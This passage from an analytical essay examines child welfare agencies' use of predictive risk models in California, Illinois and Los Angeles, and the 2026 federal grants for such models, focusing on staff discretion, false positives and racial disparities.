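NCCPR, citing reporting by The Imprint, a child welfare news outlet, says the department made its decision after consulting widely and concluding that the model was overlooking real threats to children's safety and risked worsening racial bias. NCCPR gives no figures for either problem and is not a neutral source. The department had dropped the project by February 2022, although the developers' web page still describes California as planning to implement the model.

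Both reported reasons concern the model's predictions rather than staff discretion. NCCPR itself also argues that workers will seldom override a high score, because they know what would happen if they ignored one and a child died. That fear is realistic, but Allegheny's staff still often closed "mandatory" referrals under Version 1.

Later evidence from Allegheny also weakens the racial equity argument, at least as a general case against such tools. Rittenhouse (2026) describes equity concerns as a primary constraint on adopting algorithms, yet finds that the AFST reduced racial disparities in screening and removals. California did not have that evidence when it decided, and because it was considering a different model, a result from Allegheny could not have shown whether that model would miss children in danger.

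### Illinois and the trouble with predicting deaths

Illinois bought a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback from Eckerd Connects, a child welfare contractor. According to The Chronicle of Social Change, Eckerd had developed it in Hillsborough County, Florida, to identify children who could return to their parents only if caseworkers watched the family closely. In Illinois, the tool rated children who were the subject of hotline allegations, and the rating was supposed to indicate their risk of being killed or severely injured within two years.

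The Chicago Tribune obtained the ratings, and Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017) reproduced its findings. More than 4,100 children were rated 90 percent or higher, and 369 children under nine were rated 100 percent. Taken literally, the ratings meant that nearly 3,700 of the 4,100 would be killed or severely injured. The software also gave little warning of several high-profile deaths.

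Eckerd defended the number of high ratings as a small share of all the cases it had analyzed. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reported that Eckerd also said it would reword its alerts to focus on how a case resembled past ones instead of what would happen next. If the ratings measured resemblance, showing them as percentages was a serious mistake, because a caseworker can reasonably discount a resemblance to old cases but would find it much harder to explain doing nothing about a child with a "100 percent" chance of death or serious injury.

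The alerts also went to front-line caseworkers who had not been trained in the system. Route Fifty reported that the alerts should have gone to supervisors. The caseworkers remained free to use their judgment, but thousands of urgent and confusing alerts did little to help them decide which child to see first.

In December 2017 the agency's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much," the Associated Press (2017) reported. Eckerd Connects blamed the data Illinois had supplied, saying the state had acknowledged multiple errors in it. Walker's department was planning to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and was considering a change in the law to let it keep records of past unproven allegations. The model may therefore have been missing part of many families' histories.

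The Center for Health Journalism's *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?* (2019) adds that Illinois canceled the contract partly because the algorithm was proprietary. In 2022 the Associated Press mentioned Illinois while discussing concerns about reliability and racial disparities. But Walker's published comments are about reliability, so Illinois is poor evidence that concerns about race have stopped agencies from using these tools.

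Los Angeles had a similar experience with a commercial product, AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). The county began testing it in 2014 and dropped it three years later after officials complained of thousands of false positives, according to StateScoop's *Won’t somebody think of the children*. NCCPR reports that 95 percent of AURA's warnings that something terrible would happen were wrong.

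A figure like that is hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 children suffer a severe injury, and a model flags a group in which the rate is ten times higher. Identifying that group is useful, but 95 percent of the children in it will not be severely injured. Allegheny's developers avoided this problem by predicting removal from the home instead.

### How far discretion was the reason

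| | Stage reached | Reported reasons about how staff could use the tool | Reported reasons about the model, its data or its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's state model | Research only | None | Missed safety threats; risk of worsening racial bias |
| Los Angeles's AURA | Testing | None directly, though false alarms would have taken up staff time | Thousands of false positives |
| Illinois's Rapid Safety Feedback | In use | Too many alerts; confusing wording; untrained recipients | Missed deaths; errors in the records; proprietary algorithm |

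The reported reasons in these cases do not include cost, and the only legal difficulty concerned Illinois's records. None of the three agencies reported a conflict like the one Oregon described, where a new screening procedure had no place for the score.

Complaints about using the tool come from Illinois, where caseworkers had to work with it. California caseworkers never received scores, so the absence of complaints there does not mean that they would have trusted a score or felt free to reject one. An agency that stops at the research stage can learn whether a model ranks past cases well, but not whether staff can use the ranking sensibly.

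### Los Angeles moved the model past the hotline

Los Angeles County began its next attempt in August 2021, after 18 months of planning, in three of its regional offices: Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. This is according to *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), by the county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS). Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped lead the work, as they had in Allegheny, but Los Angeles used the model at a different stage.

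Hotline staff first decide, without the model, whether to investigate. Once they open an investigation, the model estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. If the case falls in the riskiest 10 percent, the investigator's supervisor receives a notice that it needs "enhanced support." Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe this as placing the model between decision points rather than at one.

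The notice is meant to change how closely the agency works on a case. A supervisor who learns that an inexperienced worker has a complicated investigation can give that worker more help. The office can also bring in specialists and community organizations at the start of the investigation. The flag does not predetermine whether the agency finds abuse or removes a child.

The county had practical reasons for aiming its tool at supervisors. One supervisor told the researchers in 2020 that the department had hired 3,000 workers in four years and that many supervisors were also new. Official reviews had found two problems that a hotline score would not have fixed: overloaded and inexperienced staff were handling difficult investigations, and workers often completed risk assessments late or inaccurately.

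Supervisors in the pilot offices also receive a nightly updated overview report on every open investigation, whether or not the model has flagged it. The report summarizes the family's history, which takes time to assemble from California's old case management system. Supervisors can therefore still notice a case that the model hasn't flagged. The report probably also makes the flag easier to question than a bare number would be, because the supervisor can look at the history directly.

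Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues trained the model on referrals from 2016 and 2017, using LASSO regression and 292 predictors that included the current allegation but not race. Its AUC was 0.83. Of the children it would have flagged, 57 percent entered foster care within two years, compared with 9 percent of the others. It would have flagged 41 percent of the children who entered care, so supervisors who looked only at flagged cases would have missed most of these children.

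About a third of the children who entered care did so because of the investigation already under way, which left little time to prevent the removal. Nearly two thirds entered after another referral, and the county hopes that better supervision and earlier services will help these children's families.

The researchers report that flagged Black, Hispanic and white children entered care at similar rates, between 53 and 58 percent. But their figures imply that the model would have flagged about 16 percent of investigated Black children, compared with 10 percent of white children and 9 percent of Hispanic children. This gap may be welcome if a flag brings a family useful help, but Black families would face more suspicion if that is mainly what a flag brings.

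Los Angeles County also used the model to look for unnecessary investigations of Black families. It selected recently closed cases with low predicted risk in which the investigator had not confirmed any abuse. Reviewers then read the files and asked whether the hotline could safely have sent the family to a community service instead. Allegheny's low-risk protocol, by contrast, uses low scores to preset the decision on incoming referrals. Because Los Angeles reviewed cases only after they had closed, the review could not spare those families an investigation, but there was also no risk of a wrong score closing a new report.

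The Los Angeles design protects discretion at the hotline but creates a new risk during the investigation. Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer withheld scores from investigators, whereas in Los Angeles the investigator's supervisor knows that the model has predicted the child is likely to enter foster care. Closer attention might keep the family together, or it might make removal more likely and so help the prediction come true.

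NCCPR also objected to how the county introduced the model, accusing it of quietly using the tool for three months without giving the affected communities a chance to object. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues write that several years of community feedback shaped the design, including the choice to predict removal, which involves lawyers and a court. Both accounts could be true, since the county could have consulted people about the model without telling them when it went live.

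The county also went back to Drake and Jonson-Reid, whose earlier review the state had criticized, to review the pilot's ethics. They found no ethical concerns beyond those of existing practice. NCCPR points out that Drake has co-written an article with Putnam-Hornstein on race in child welfare, so a reviewer without that tie would have been more persuasive.

In September 2024 Los Angeles County announced that it would keep the tool permanently and extend it to three more offices. DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) claims significant improvements, based on data through December 2023 on deaths, near-deaths and repeat reports. DCFS also reported no increase in racial disparities. The announcement gives no figures for these outcomes, and the model's developers took part in the analysis. Deaths and near-deaths are rare enough that a few cases could change the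 result for three offices. The pilot may well have helped, but the analysis is much weaker evidence than Larimer's randomized trial.

### Federal encouragement in 2026

The federal government now promotes predictive models. On March 5, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published a brief that lists hotline screening and the supervision of open investigations among the models' uses. On May 28, ACF (2026) announced $6 million to help agencies pilot such models. The announcement gives the brief's date as March 2025, but the brief's own page and its reference to a December 2025 meeting indicate 2026.

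ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) limits applications to state, territorial and tribal agencies, although counties have run most of the tools described here. ACF expected to make ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, for three-year projects starting on September 30, 2026. The first round of applications closed in July, and the recipients are unconfirmed.

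The terms leave the main choices about discretion to each agency. Applicants must explain how they will set and evaluate risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides." This implies that a project may have a threshold and that staff should have some way to depart from it. ACF does not prescribe who may override, whether they must give a reason or who should see the score. A project could copy Allegheny's defaults or show an advisory score as Larimer did.

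ACF wants applicants to have experience in reducing bias, but, as far as the law allows, it bars them from spending grant money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. It is unclear whether a grantee could pay for a review like Los Angeles's of investigations involving Black children. That review may be among the most useful parts of the Los Angeles design for a state that shares California's worries.

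Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America and supports the technology, said in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that a model could be useful but would not fix everything behind poor decisions, especially during a staffing crisis. Earlier experience in Illinois showed that an alert achieves little when the person receiving it has neither the training nor the time to respond.

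### What is known about the newest adopters

Advocates tend to describe the newer tools in general terms. FREOPP (2026), the think tank that published Brodsky's *Recognize*, argues that agencies already have useful records but cannot use them quickly or consistently enough. It says the leading agencies use their models to support staff, who make the final decisions. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an advocacy document on the North Carolina legislature's website, says the same about staff and advises states to leave race and geography out of the model and to keep control of it.

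For Northampton County in Pennsylvania, Arapahoe County in Colorado, and Idaho, it is unconfirmed who sees a score, whether any score presets a decision, and what staff must do to override it.

The general assurance cannot fill that gap, because it would be equally true of Allegheny's defaults and Larimer's optional score.
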